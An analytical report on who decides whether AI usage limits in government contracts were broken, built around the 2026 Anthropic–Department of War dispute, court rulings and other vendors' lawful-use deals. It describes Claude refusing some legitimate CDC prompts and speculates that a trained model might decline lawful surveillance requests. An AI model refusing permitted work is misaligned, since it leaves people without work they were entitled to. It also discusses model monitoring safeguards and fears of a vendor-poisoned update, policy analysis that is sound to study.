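# Who Decides Whether an AI Usage Red Line Has Been Violated in a Government Contract

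## What it takes to decide that a limit was broken

Companies that develop large AI models usually attach conditions when they sell them to governments. A usage limit, or red line, is a use that the vendor says it will not permit. Most of the argument so far has been over two limits, which bar mass surveillance of a country's own people and weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Technology sellers often restrict use, for example in certain countries or industries or by children, as Chatham House notes in *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026).

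Unlike most customers, though, a government may run the product on classified networks that the vendor cannot inspect. If the contract refers to laws and directives, government lawyers interpret them, and government officials wrote some of them. So when someone alleges that an agency crossed a line, much depends on who has the authority to decide whether it did. This question became public in early 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell out with the US Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) over these two limits.

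### How a model reaches an agency

An agency can sign a contract with the developer, rent the model through a cloud provider, or have a prime contractor, the firm that holds the main contract with the government, supply a larger product that includes the model. The US government has obtained Claude in more than one of these ways. According to the March 2026 *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since November 2024 through a partnership with the data-analysis firm Palantir. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* includes Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, in the same partnership. Anthropic and the department made a direct agreement, worth up to $200 million, in July 2025. Rosen writes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that Palantir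 is also the main channel through which Anthropic's models reach the British Ministry of Defence.

The legal form of the purchase matters as much as the channel. *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026), by Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, describes the main forms. If an agency buys AI as an ordinary commercial product under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main US rulebook for government purchasing, the starting point is the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses. The agency can ask for wider rights, but the vendor has to agree and will often want something in return. An agency that adds an AI feature to office software it already licenses gets the terms of the old licence. One that orders from the catalogue of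 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, gets the terms that agency negotiated and has little power to change them. Part 15 of the regulation allows an agency to negotiate tailored terms, but the process is slow. "Other transaction" agreements fall outside the regulation, so their terms are whatever the two sides wrote down. The Pentagon used these in 2025 for its agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

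When the government buys AI through a contractor, there are at least two agreements. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, notes that the developer's terms with the contractor may carry different rights and remedies from the government's terms. An agency could therefore comply with its own agreement and still do something that the developer had forbidden the contractor to allow. The developer's complaint would then be against the contractor, who may not have known what the agency was doing.

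### Where the limit sits

A limit can be written into the contract or into the vendor's usage policy, which binds a customer only if the contract includes it. It can also be built into the safety stack, the technical safeguards around a model: refusals the developer trained into it, classifiers that screen requests, and monitoring. Or it can be only a public promise, in a blog post or an interview, which places no duty on the customer and puts only the vendor's reputation at stake.

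Most vendors use several of these at once, and the layers can differ between customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the version of Claude for national security users had different safeguards from the civilian one, and that a government addendum removed some restrictions in the ordinary usage policy. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit judges noted that technical restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested.

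A classifier that blocks a request applies a limit before anyone has argued about what the limit means, so in practice the engineers who set its threshold did the interpreting. Their interpretation can conflict with the contract. For example, a contract might have a lawful-use clause, which lets the government use the system for any purpose the law allows, while the safety stack blocks something lawful. Tillipman raises this problem in Washington Technology about OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, and says that which one prevails depends on contract language outsiders haven't seen.

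### Four steps, and a search of phone records

Deciding whether a limit was violated requires answering four questions: what the words mean, what somebody did, whether the act falls under the words, and what consequences follow. A hypothetical case shows how these questions differ. A federal agency buys a file of phone-location records from a data broker. After a protest in a city square, the agency has a model identify every phone that was near the square that evening and list where each one is located overnight. The contract forbids "mass domestic surveillance" but does not define it.

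The first step is to decide what the limit means. "Mass" might refer to the millions of people in the file, to the four thousand in the results, or to the lack of any particular suspect. "Surveillance" might require the agency to gather the data itself, or it might include searching data the agency bought. Vendors' real clauses are similarly ambiguous. OpenAI published an amended term in March 2026 that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. Tillipman observes that without a definition the parties may debate whether this covers only deliberate monitoring of people, or also personal information that emerges as a by-product of a broader task. Referring to existing law would not necessarily help, because that law has gaps that Rosen says are in some cases open to contested interpretation. Whoever can give a reading that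 the other side must act on has interpretive authority.

Deciding whether a limit was broken also requires knowing how the model was used. The agency knows what it asked for and why. A contractor whose platform carried the request may have a log of it. The developer may see the request if it runs the model on its own servers, but may see nothing if the model runs on a classified network. Even a full record of the request could mislead, because an instruction to filter a table of coordinates by distance and time could concern a protest without mentioning it.

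Two sides that agree on the contract's wording and the facts can still disagree about whether the wording covers the act. Suppose both accept that "mass" means a search without individual suspicion, and both have the log. The agency says that someone threw a firebomb at the protest and that it was looking for that one person. The developer replies that the agency had no suspicion about the other 3,999 people whose homes are now on its list. Neither has misread the contract or the log, so somebody has to judge whether suspicion of one unknown person in a crowd counts as individual suspicion.

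If the decision is that the agency crossed the line, the result may be suspension of the service, termination of the contract, damages, or nothing. The power to impose a remedy may also belong to a different party. For example, a judge might have the power to interpret the clause, while the agency has the only log and only the developer can shut off the service. One party can also control every step, as when an agency's own lawyers interpret the clause, check the agency's own records, decide that the search was allowed, and close the case.

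### Three candidates

There are three obvious candidates for the job: the vendor, the government customer and some third party.

The case for letting the vendor decide is that it knows how its model fails. According to a summary by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic was worried partly that a model used for surveillance might retrieve far more than its users intended and so break civil liberties law by accident. In the phone example, the agency may sincerely believe that it ran a narrow search, while the vendor's testers know that the model tends to return too much. This is a good reason to listen to the vendor on whether an act falls under a limit, at least where the limit exists because of the model's defects. However, the vendor can't determine what the agency did just from knowing how the model fails.

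The argument for letting the customer decide is democratic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed a court brief on the government's side, holds that the terms of war belong with "those most accountable to the American people" and not with profit-seeking corporations. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. The argument is strongest on what the military should be allowed to do. It is weaker on violations, because a government that signed a contract with a limit in it has already made its accountable decision, and whether it then kept to the limit is a separate question. Accountability to voters also offers little protection against a secret search they never hear about.

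The argument for a third party is that nobody should judge their own case. The agency wants to protect its mission and avoid embarrassment, and the vendor wants to protect its reputation and revenue. An outsider's ruling may also carry more authority. Nollkaemper (2016), in *Grounds for the Application of International Rules of Interpretation in National Courts*, argues that a court's reading of a treaty has more authority than a foreign ministry's, and that other states are more likely to accept it, because people expect courts to be independent of politicians. But an outsider starts out knowing neither the model nor the operation, so it must rely on the parties for that information or get powers of inspection.

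### When each side reads the text for itself

International lawyers have long dealt with the absence of a judge, and they call the result auto-interpretation. The standard reference is Leo Gross's 1953 article *States as Organs of International Law and the Problem of Autointerpretation*. Nollkaemper, drawing on Gross and the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, explains that where no central body has the power to interpret the law and apply it to the facts, each state's own organs establish the facts, interpret the law and decide whether an act conforms to it. The accused and accusing states can therefore reach contradictory findings on whether a violation occurred, with nobody able to choose between them.

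Nollkaemper cites the view that vagueness is a central part of what makes international law acceptable, since states can sign a text that each reads in its own way. Negotiators for a vendor and an agency might both accept the phrase "mass domestic surveillance" for the same reason, and discover only later that they had agreed on little beyond the wording.

Unlike a treaty between sovereigns, an American government contract can be disputed before a tribunal. But Tillipman writes that under a lawful-use clause the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment", with the contractor's recourse coming months or years after the contested use. The search of the phone records takes an evening, and during that time, unless the safety stack intervenes, the parties are in much the same position as Gross's states.

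Writing a better contract helps only up to a point, according to economists who have worked on the problem since the 1980s. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), a revised version of Hart's Nobel lecture, describes actual contracts as poorly worded, ambiguous and missing important things. Hart and Sanford Grossman came to see the critical question as who has the right to decide about what is missing. They called this the residual control right and concluded that it belongs to whoever owns the asset. In the example from *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986), a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. If the book sells well and the contract has no term about a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one.

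Their model has two dates. At date 0 two firms sign a contract, and soon afterwards the manager of each firm i makes an investment a_i in the relationship. At date 1 somebody has to choose q_i, the way firm i's assets will work. Manager i's benefit is

B_i[a_i, φ_i(q_1, q_2)]

where φ_i stands for the effect of both firms' choices on manager i. The choices q_1 and q_2 are too complicated to describe at date 0, so all that the contract can do is say who will make them. By date 1 the relevant choice has become clear and the two sides can bargain over it. In the model that bargaining always ends efficiently. The holder of the right comes out of it with a larger share, however, and since both managers foresee this at date 0, the allocation of the right changes how much each is willing to invest.

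Hart's illustration is a power plant built next to a coal mine. Ten years on, the purity of the coal turns out to depend on its ash content, which the contract does not mention. The mine can lawfully deliver dirty coal and charge a high price for switching, because the plant has nowhere else to go. Foreseeing this, the plant's owners might have built somewhere less convenient, or bought the mine. (Hart developed the theory further with John Moore, to cover many assets and many workers.)

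A military that arranges its work around one company's model is in much the same position as the power plant. If the developer keeps the right to decide about uses that nobody listed, it can refuse one at a bad moment. Tillipman says the government accepted OpenAI's terms partly because they removed that risk. A lawful-use clause gives this right, which economists call the residual right, to the customer for any lawful use. The developer then has a worry of its own, because it has built a special version of its product for a buyer who may use it in ways the developer never tested.

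Grossman and Hart's theory fits imperfectly because it assumes that both sides have the same information at date 1, and a developer that cannot see the phone search cannot bargain over it. They concede in a footnote that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right, in which case control also determines who learns what. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raise a deeper objection. Roughly, they argue that parties who can foresee their payoffs could agree in advance on a procedure for settling even the events they cannot describe, which leaves it unclear why ownership should matter so much. VoxEU credits that argument with turning Hart's later research away from residual control rights. The objection damages the theory as an explanation of why firms exist, but somebody would still need to run the agreed procedure, and usage limits require only the more modest claim that no list of forbidden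 uses covers every case and that the power to decide the rest is worth contesting.

### Five tests

Whoever gets the job, five questions help to predict whether the arrangement will work.

1. Can the decider see the facts? For the phone search this means the request, the file and the results, together with enough context to know that there was a protest.
2. Is the decider independent? It matters who pays and appoints them, who can dismiss them, and whether they lose anything by ruling one way.
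3. Is the decision fast enough? A judgment two years later might bring damages or discourage the next search, but by then the agency has had the four thousand addresses for two years.
4. Does the finding bind? Some deciders have interpretive authority. Others publish an opinion which the agency may read and put aside.
5. What does ignoring it cost? This can diverge from whether the finding binds. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off the agency the same night on the strength of a reading that binds nobody, whereas a tribunal may issue a binding decision against a government that would rather pay damages than stop searching.

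## Anthropic and the Department of War: a limit the vendor could not monitor

From 2024 until early 2026, the US military used Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the relationship collapsed, the two sides were fighting over whether those prohibitions would stay in the contract. Anthropic did not accuse the department of breaking either one. Based on the public record from their lawsuits, Anthropic had almost no way to detect a violation.

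The fullest account is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin signed on 27 August. A court grants summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, only where no important fact is in genuine dispute. The government therefore had strong reason to contest Anthropic's description of its technology, but it mostly did not.

### From clearance to exclusion

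The department did not object to the two prohibitions at first. While both were in force, its counterintelligence and security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company the direct agreement of July 2025. The department had been using Claude Gov, the versions of Claude built for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. According to the Northern District of California, by January 2026 the looser usage policy for that work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection.

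In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform the department runs. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a lawful-use clause ("for all lawful uses") that also covered the department's contractors. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of the restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December until 4 March. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include a lawful-use clause.

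Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, who attended, described the meeting to the Northern District of California, and the government did not dispute the account. By that account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and said nothing about the models being unsafe or open to tampering. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

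Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The following afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. On 3 March he made formal determinations under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, and within days the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Claude from their systems. On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

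Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit review exclusions under section 4713. On 26 March, Lin suspended the President's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. In weighing the harm to each side, the judges described Anthropic's as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the court's case file, and were unwilling to manage the department's supply of AI during a war.

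### What Anthropic could see

Lin described the two prohibitions as a "purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Suppose a unit of the department had used Claude Gov for the search of phone-location records described earlier. The model's monitoring safeguard would have given the request a risk score and stored the score, but the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not read the scores or the prompts. The safeguard also could not block the request or change the answer, whereas similar safeguards in the commercial product can detect some harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Even if an official had reported the search to Anthropic, the company could not have stopped it, because Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the department's systems.

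Anthropic could influence only the next model. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic has to train another to replace it. The department and outside cloud companies then test the new model on prompts that imitate real tasks, and the department decides whether to deploy it. Anthropic answers questions and requests during these tests but does not run or supervise them.

Anthropic could therefore learn of a violation only if someone told it, perhaps a journalist or a partner such as Palantir. Acting on that information would also have been awkward. The department's platform partners had agreed to the usage policy, so Anthropic would have had to complain first to a partner. That route had the difficulty Tillipman raised, that a partner's agreement with Anthropic need not match its agreement with the department. If the partner did nothing, Anthropic could go to court, which is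 slow, or decline to supply its next model. The department had the prompts and knew what each operation was for, so it ended up judging its own compliance, although no clause gave it that role.

Claude's training complicates this picture a little. Anthropic trains its models to follow a written set of principles it calls a constitution. The D.C. Circuit judges quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who listed "individual privacy and political freedom" among the values this training makes Claude respect. A model trained this way might decline a surveillance request without anyone at Anthropic knowing. The refusal would stop or at least delay the use, even though no one had found a violation. It could also stop a lawful search that the contract allowed, and Anthropic would be no better able to detect the mistake.

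### The telephone call

Michael set out the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum of 2 March, the only analysis behind the section 3252 designation. Among other things, he accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a later declaration, he said this referred to a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company "in real time" for authorisation if it wanted an exception to a red line.

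Lin understood the same conversation as an offer by Anthropic to allow some exceptions to the prohibitions, which had none. The Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

Both descriptions could be accurate. An exception by telephone loosened the limit in the contract then in force. But the department wanted a contract in which only the law limited its use, and compared with that, the arrangement meant an officer with minutes to act might have to find a company executive and get permission. Michael's objection is reasonable on that comparison, though "approval role" suggests that Anthropic wanted to judge operations generally, and nothing in the record supports that.

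The call would also have let the vendor rule before the use, whereas a violation is normally found afterward. The vendor would have had a description of the facts, which it otherwise lacked. But that description would have come from the officer who wanted the exception, and only if the officer already thought the planned use would violate the limit. An officer who took "mass surveillance" to mean collecting new data, and was only searching a purchased file, would have had no reason to call. The arrangement could have dealt with emergencies, but it would have done little about disagreements over what the words mean, which are the harder cases.

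### The question about an operation

Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in warfighting systems while operations were under way. In a declaration of 17 March, he traced this to a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a company supplying the department with operational software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report on the September ruling, the court file included press articles about the episode, which reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode left "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

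Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood. Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection to the use in question, and the government did not dispute that he had said so. In his public statement of 26 February, he wrote that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations". The court for the Northern District of California could not tell from the record whether the executive had been asking if Claude was up to the task, if the operation was legal or moral, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

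The opening pages of the D.C. Circuit opinion describe the episode in stronger terms, as a dispute over "whether the contractual prohibitions barred the use of Claude" in an operation abroad, which left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. The facts Lin recounts show little sign of a dispute. Michael's memorandum described the use as "clearly permitted" under the terms of the prime contractor's agreement, and Amodei said he had no objection. This is the only time in the record that both sides took a position on whether a real use was allowed, and they agreed.

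The majority could reply that the department was entitled to worry before anyone objected. But a vendor with no logs to read can do little except ask the contractor whether its terms are being followed. Anthropic's executive asked something, and the department counted the question as evidence that the company was hostile. Lin rejected that inference, writing that a supplier does not become a potential adversary whenever it "asks probing questions". Because the D.C. Circuit upheld an exclusion that rested partly on this episode, a vendor's lawyers might now advise against asking.

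### Veto and reliability

Hegseth's central charge was that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Supporters of the department made the argument in more measured terms. Thayer of AFPI wrote that Lin, in her ruling, gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty created when a vendor the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses". Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* raises a related concern about "reverse regulation", in which private firms set the terms on which public institutions may use a critical technology. It acknowledges that such restrictions are generally legal and common, but expresses unease about companies using their leverage to settle basic questions of privacy and national security.

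The word "veto" covers two separate claims. The first is that the contract would forbid the department to do things the law allows, which was true. Lawyers would have to clear any use near the limit, some would be cautious, and a disagreement could arise in the middle of an operation. A customer that intends to obey its contracts therefore has good reason not to sign one it finds vague.

The other claim was that Anthropic could stop the software. Michael's memorandum warned that the company might disable Claude or change the model's behaviour during combat if it felt someone had crossed its red lines, and his declaration of 17 March repeated the warning. His declaration of 24 March discussed only the danger in model updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were telling the Northern District of California that the department's "true concern" was not real-time access but the possibility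 that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update. Lin treated the change as one sign among several that the official reasons were a pretext. At the least, the department had excluded a supplier on a technical theory that it stopped defending within a month, and Lin thought Anthropic could readily have corrected the mistake if asked.

Anthropic mainly argued that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed restrictions came from the company's knowledge of "how these particular models behave", and that he did not want to second-guess the department's operations. He accepted that the department makes military decisions. He also offered repeatedly to help it move to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable. That offer answers much of the objection about dependence,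 although removing Claude would take up to six months by the department's own timetable.

The reliability argument fits weapons better than surveillance. Better training could reduce the risk that Claude retrieves more than its user intended. But Anthropic also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". That is an opinion about what the law should be, and a more accurate model would make the problem worse. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

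The difference affects who could sensibly decide whether a use is allowed. If a limit exists because a model makes too many errors, a testing laboratory can measure them, and the parties could agree in advance on an error rate below which the limit would no longer apply. Testing cannot determine how much lawful surveillance is too much, so on that question the department's argument about elected government is stronger and Anthropic's knowledge of its own models matters less.

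### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington within a month, partly because the two courts applied different definitions of a supply chain risk.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, "or otherwise subvert" | The same sabotage and malicious insertion, extraction of data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
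| What the law protects | National security systems | A wider class of information technology |
| Notice | Report to committees of Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency may delay if urgent |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Michael argued that Anthropic sought "an operational veto" by insisting on restrictive terms, and that this alone met the definition in section 3252. Lin disagreed. She read the statute as covering covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and defended them in the press. She reasoned that if an open disagreement over terms were enough, the Secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found too difficult to trust.

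The procedure was also defective. The Northern District of California found no evidence that anyone had considered a milder measure, although the statute requires the Secretary to determine that none is reasonably available. The department's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic over the limits it refused to drop. In the same memorandum, he declared that the operation in question had been within the terms.

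Section 4713 belongs to the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and its definition does not mention an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Act does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the passage in which Katsas accepts that Anthropic may have "noble intentions" but writes that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this view, Anthropic manipulates how Claude functions by training it. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber" and will need newer versions, which Anthropic will also have trained.

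That answer has some force, as Hart's power plant shows. A mine that cannot stop tonight's coal still has power over the plant if the plant needs coal next year. But Anthropic's power would act slowly, because the company could not interrupt a mission and the department could test a new model and refuse it. Lin thought this control over deployment dealt with any urgency. The D.C. Circuit judges who ruled for the department were more concerned about what testing might miss. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model would still be "unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

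The majority also accepted Hegseth's decision to make "a clean break" without a detailed inquiry into every possible use of Claude by each prime contractor. Anyone applying the limits would have had to examine individual uses in this way. The department did not have to show that even one planned use was both lawful and forbidden by Anthropic's terms.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Bot Mutiny reports her view that Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being treated as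 a national security threat itself.

Henderson's argument about scope seems stronger. Every developer of a large model shapes its behaviour in training, and the government conceded before the Northern District of California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. If training counts as manipulation whatever the motive, the definition covers nearly every developer, and almost the only limit left is the Secretary's own judgment that an exclusion is necessary. The majority can point out that Anthropic, unlike the other vendors, also refused the department's terms, but it is odd to call an open refusal in negotiations manipulation of a product.

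### Had Claude blocked the government's work?

The two courts also gave different accounts of whether Anthropic's restrictions had ever interfered with the government's work. The D.C. Circuit majority relied partly on government requests that Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked. The Northern District of California examined one such incident from 2025, in which staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were using the ordinary commercial Claude and it refused some of their prompts. Anthropic learned of the refusals and worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Nothing in the record suggested that the CDC was unhappy with the result or suspected malice.

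These accounts do not flatly contradict each other. Claude had refused government work, as the majority wrote, but Lin adds that the refusals came from a product with different safeguards, in an agency whose work had nothing to do with surveillance or weapons. The majority's opening summary does not distinguish the commercial product from Claude Gov, or restrictions in the software from restrictions in the contract. The distinction matters for who decides whether a red line has been violated. Both sides want to fix a classifier that mistakes a disease researcher for someone making a biological weapon, but the department could have broken its contractual promise not to conduct mass surveillance, and Claude Gov's monitoring safeguard could not have stopped it.

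The CDC incident supports the department in one respect. A vendor's general safety measures can unintentionally obstruct legitimate government work, and the user finds out when the model refuses, which is not how a commander would want to learn of the problem. But the remedy at the CDC was a better-suited version of the model, and the department already had a version suited to its own work.

### Retaliation or a failed negotiation

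Both courts considered whether the department had punished Anthropic for its public statements, which the First Amendment protects, and they interpreted much the same events in opposite ways. In the extract published in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had responded by giving it a contract. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and the department acted only after he refused the lawful-use term. Katsas therefore concluded that the dispute was about a contract. Henderson did not reach the issue, because she had already found that the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

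Lin gave more weight to the fact that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years and nobody in the department had recorded a supply chain concern until the argument reached the newspapers. Michael's memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that the government kept dealing with the company it had portrayed as a saboteur. By April, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying it. She concluded that the department might have quietly made a deal with Anthropic once it had made a public example of the company.

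The two rulings are legally compatible. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252, and held only that they did not control the 2018 Act. But the courts disagree on the facts about the government's motive. Lin reviewed a wider set of government actions, including Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, which the government's lawyers conceded no statute authorised. An order that broad looks more like punishment than a decision to remove one product from the department's systems does.

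### What the judges left open

Neither court ruled on what "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare" means, because the claims did not require it. Anthropic was challenging its exclusion, so the judges had to interpret the words "subvert" and "manipulate" in the two statutes, along with the constitutional guarantees of free speech and fair procedure. Only one factual episode, the executive's question about an operation, might have required the judges to interpret the prohibitions, but it came before them only as evidence of whether the department had reason to distrust the company.

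Anthropic's victory in California also gave it no say over how the department uses Claude. Lin emphasised that the department could choose any AI vendor it liked and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Her ruling protects the company from some kinds of retaliation for insisting on a limit, but it does not require any agency to accept the limit or tell Anthropic anything about compliance. The D.C. Circuit's ruling is more favourable to the department, because it allows the department to respond to a vendor's refusal by removing the vendor's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it.

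The ruling makes it riskier for other companies to set terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, objects that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. A vendor can still refuse a contract, but it now has to consider that refusing might lead to an exclusion that also loses it the business of other defence contractors. Before Lin's injunction, some of those contractors had begun looking for ways to stop relying on Claude, and Anthropic estimated that the government's measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

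On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or en banc (before the full court). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress required. The majority had called any such error harmless because Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March and could respond before Hegseth refused on 3 June to reverse his decision. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although Congress's own words indicate that it had different threats in mind.

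The D.C. Circuit case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. If it does, the judges will decide whether a vendor that openly insists on a limit can count as a supply chain risk. Even if they rule for Anthropic on every point, the department will still be free to buy from a company that asks for less restrictive terms.

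## OpenAI and other vendors: lawful use as the limit, with vendor-run safeguards

On 27 February 2026, the day the government cut Anthropic off, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks under a contract that permits "all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had refused. Other vendors made similar deals. Under such a clause, a unit that wants to use a model in a new way asks the department's own lawyers whether the law allows it. OpenAI says it can still protect its red lines, mainly because it runs the safeguards around its models itself.

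The policy behind these contracts is a memorandum Hegseth signed on 9 January. In it, the Department of War (2026) requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. He did not say who decides what is lawful, which in practice leaves the decision to the department's lawyers.

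He also told Emil Michael's office to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive any requirement not set by statute. He named testing and certification among the areas where he wanted fewer obstacles. OpenAI's contract relies in places on department policy, including a policy on testing, so the board could perhaps loosen OpenAI's limits without anyone amending the contract.

### Google, xAI and the rest

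Google's late-April agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", according to The Jerusalem Post. It does mention the two subjects Anthropic cared about. Tom's Hardware reports that it advises against using the system for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". The department would decide what oversight is appropriate, and it isn't clear whether enough oversight would make mass surveillance acceptable too. Google also has no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.

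Google also agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. If a filter blocked the search of phone records after the protest, the department could ask Google to change it. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly complained that his employer "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He seems to be right about the veto, but Google has not published the full text needed to tell whether the language is only aspirational.

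Less is known about xAI, which also has a deal for classified use. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contracts and amendments that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The heavily redacted documents cover the 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By September, the government had produced a document on classified deployment only for OpenAI.

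The Department of War has also announced agreements with eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority. With several vendors available, a refusal by one has little effect on the department, because a unit can send the same request to another company's model.

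### The civilian clause

In March, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed an even stronger term for civilian agencies. The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies, and the clause would have overridden any conflicting usage policy. It did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, so they would presumably have had to switch off filters around the model but could have kept its trained refusals.

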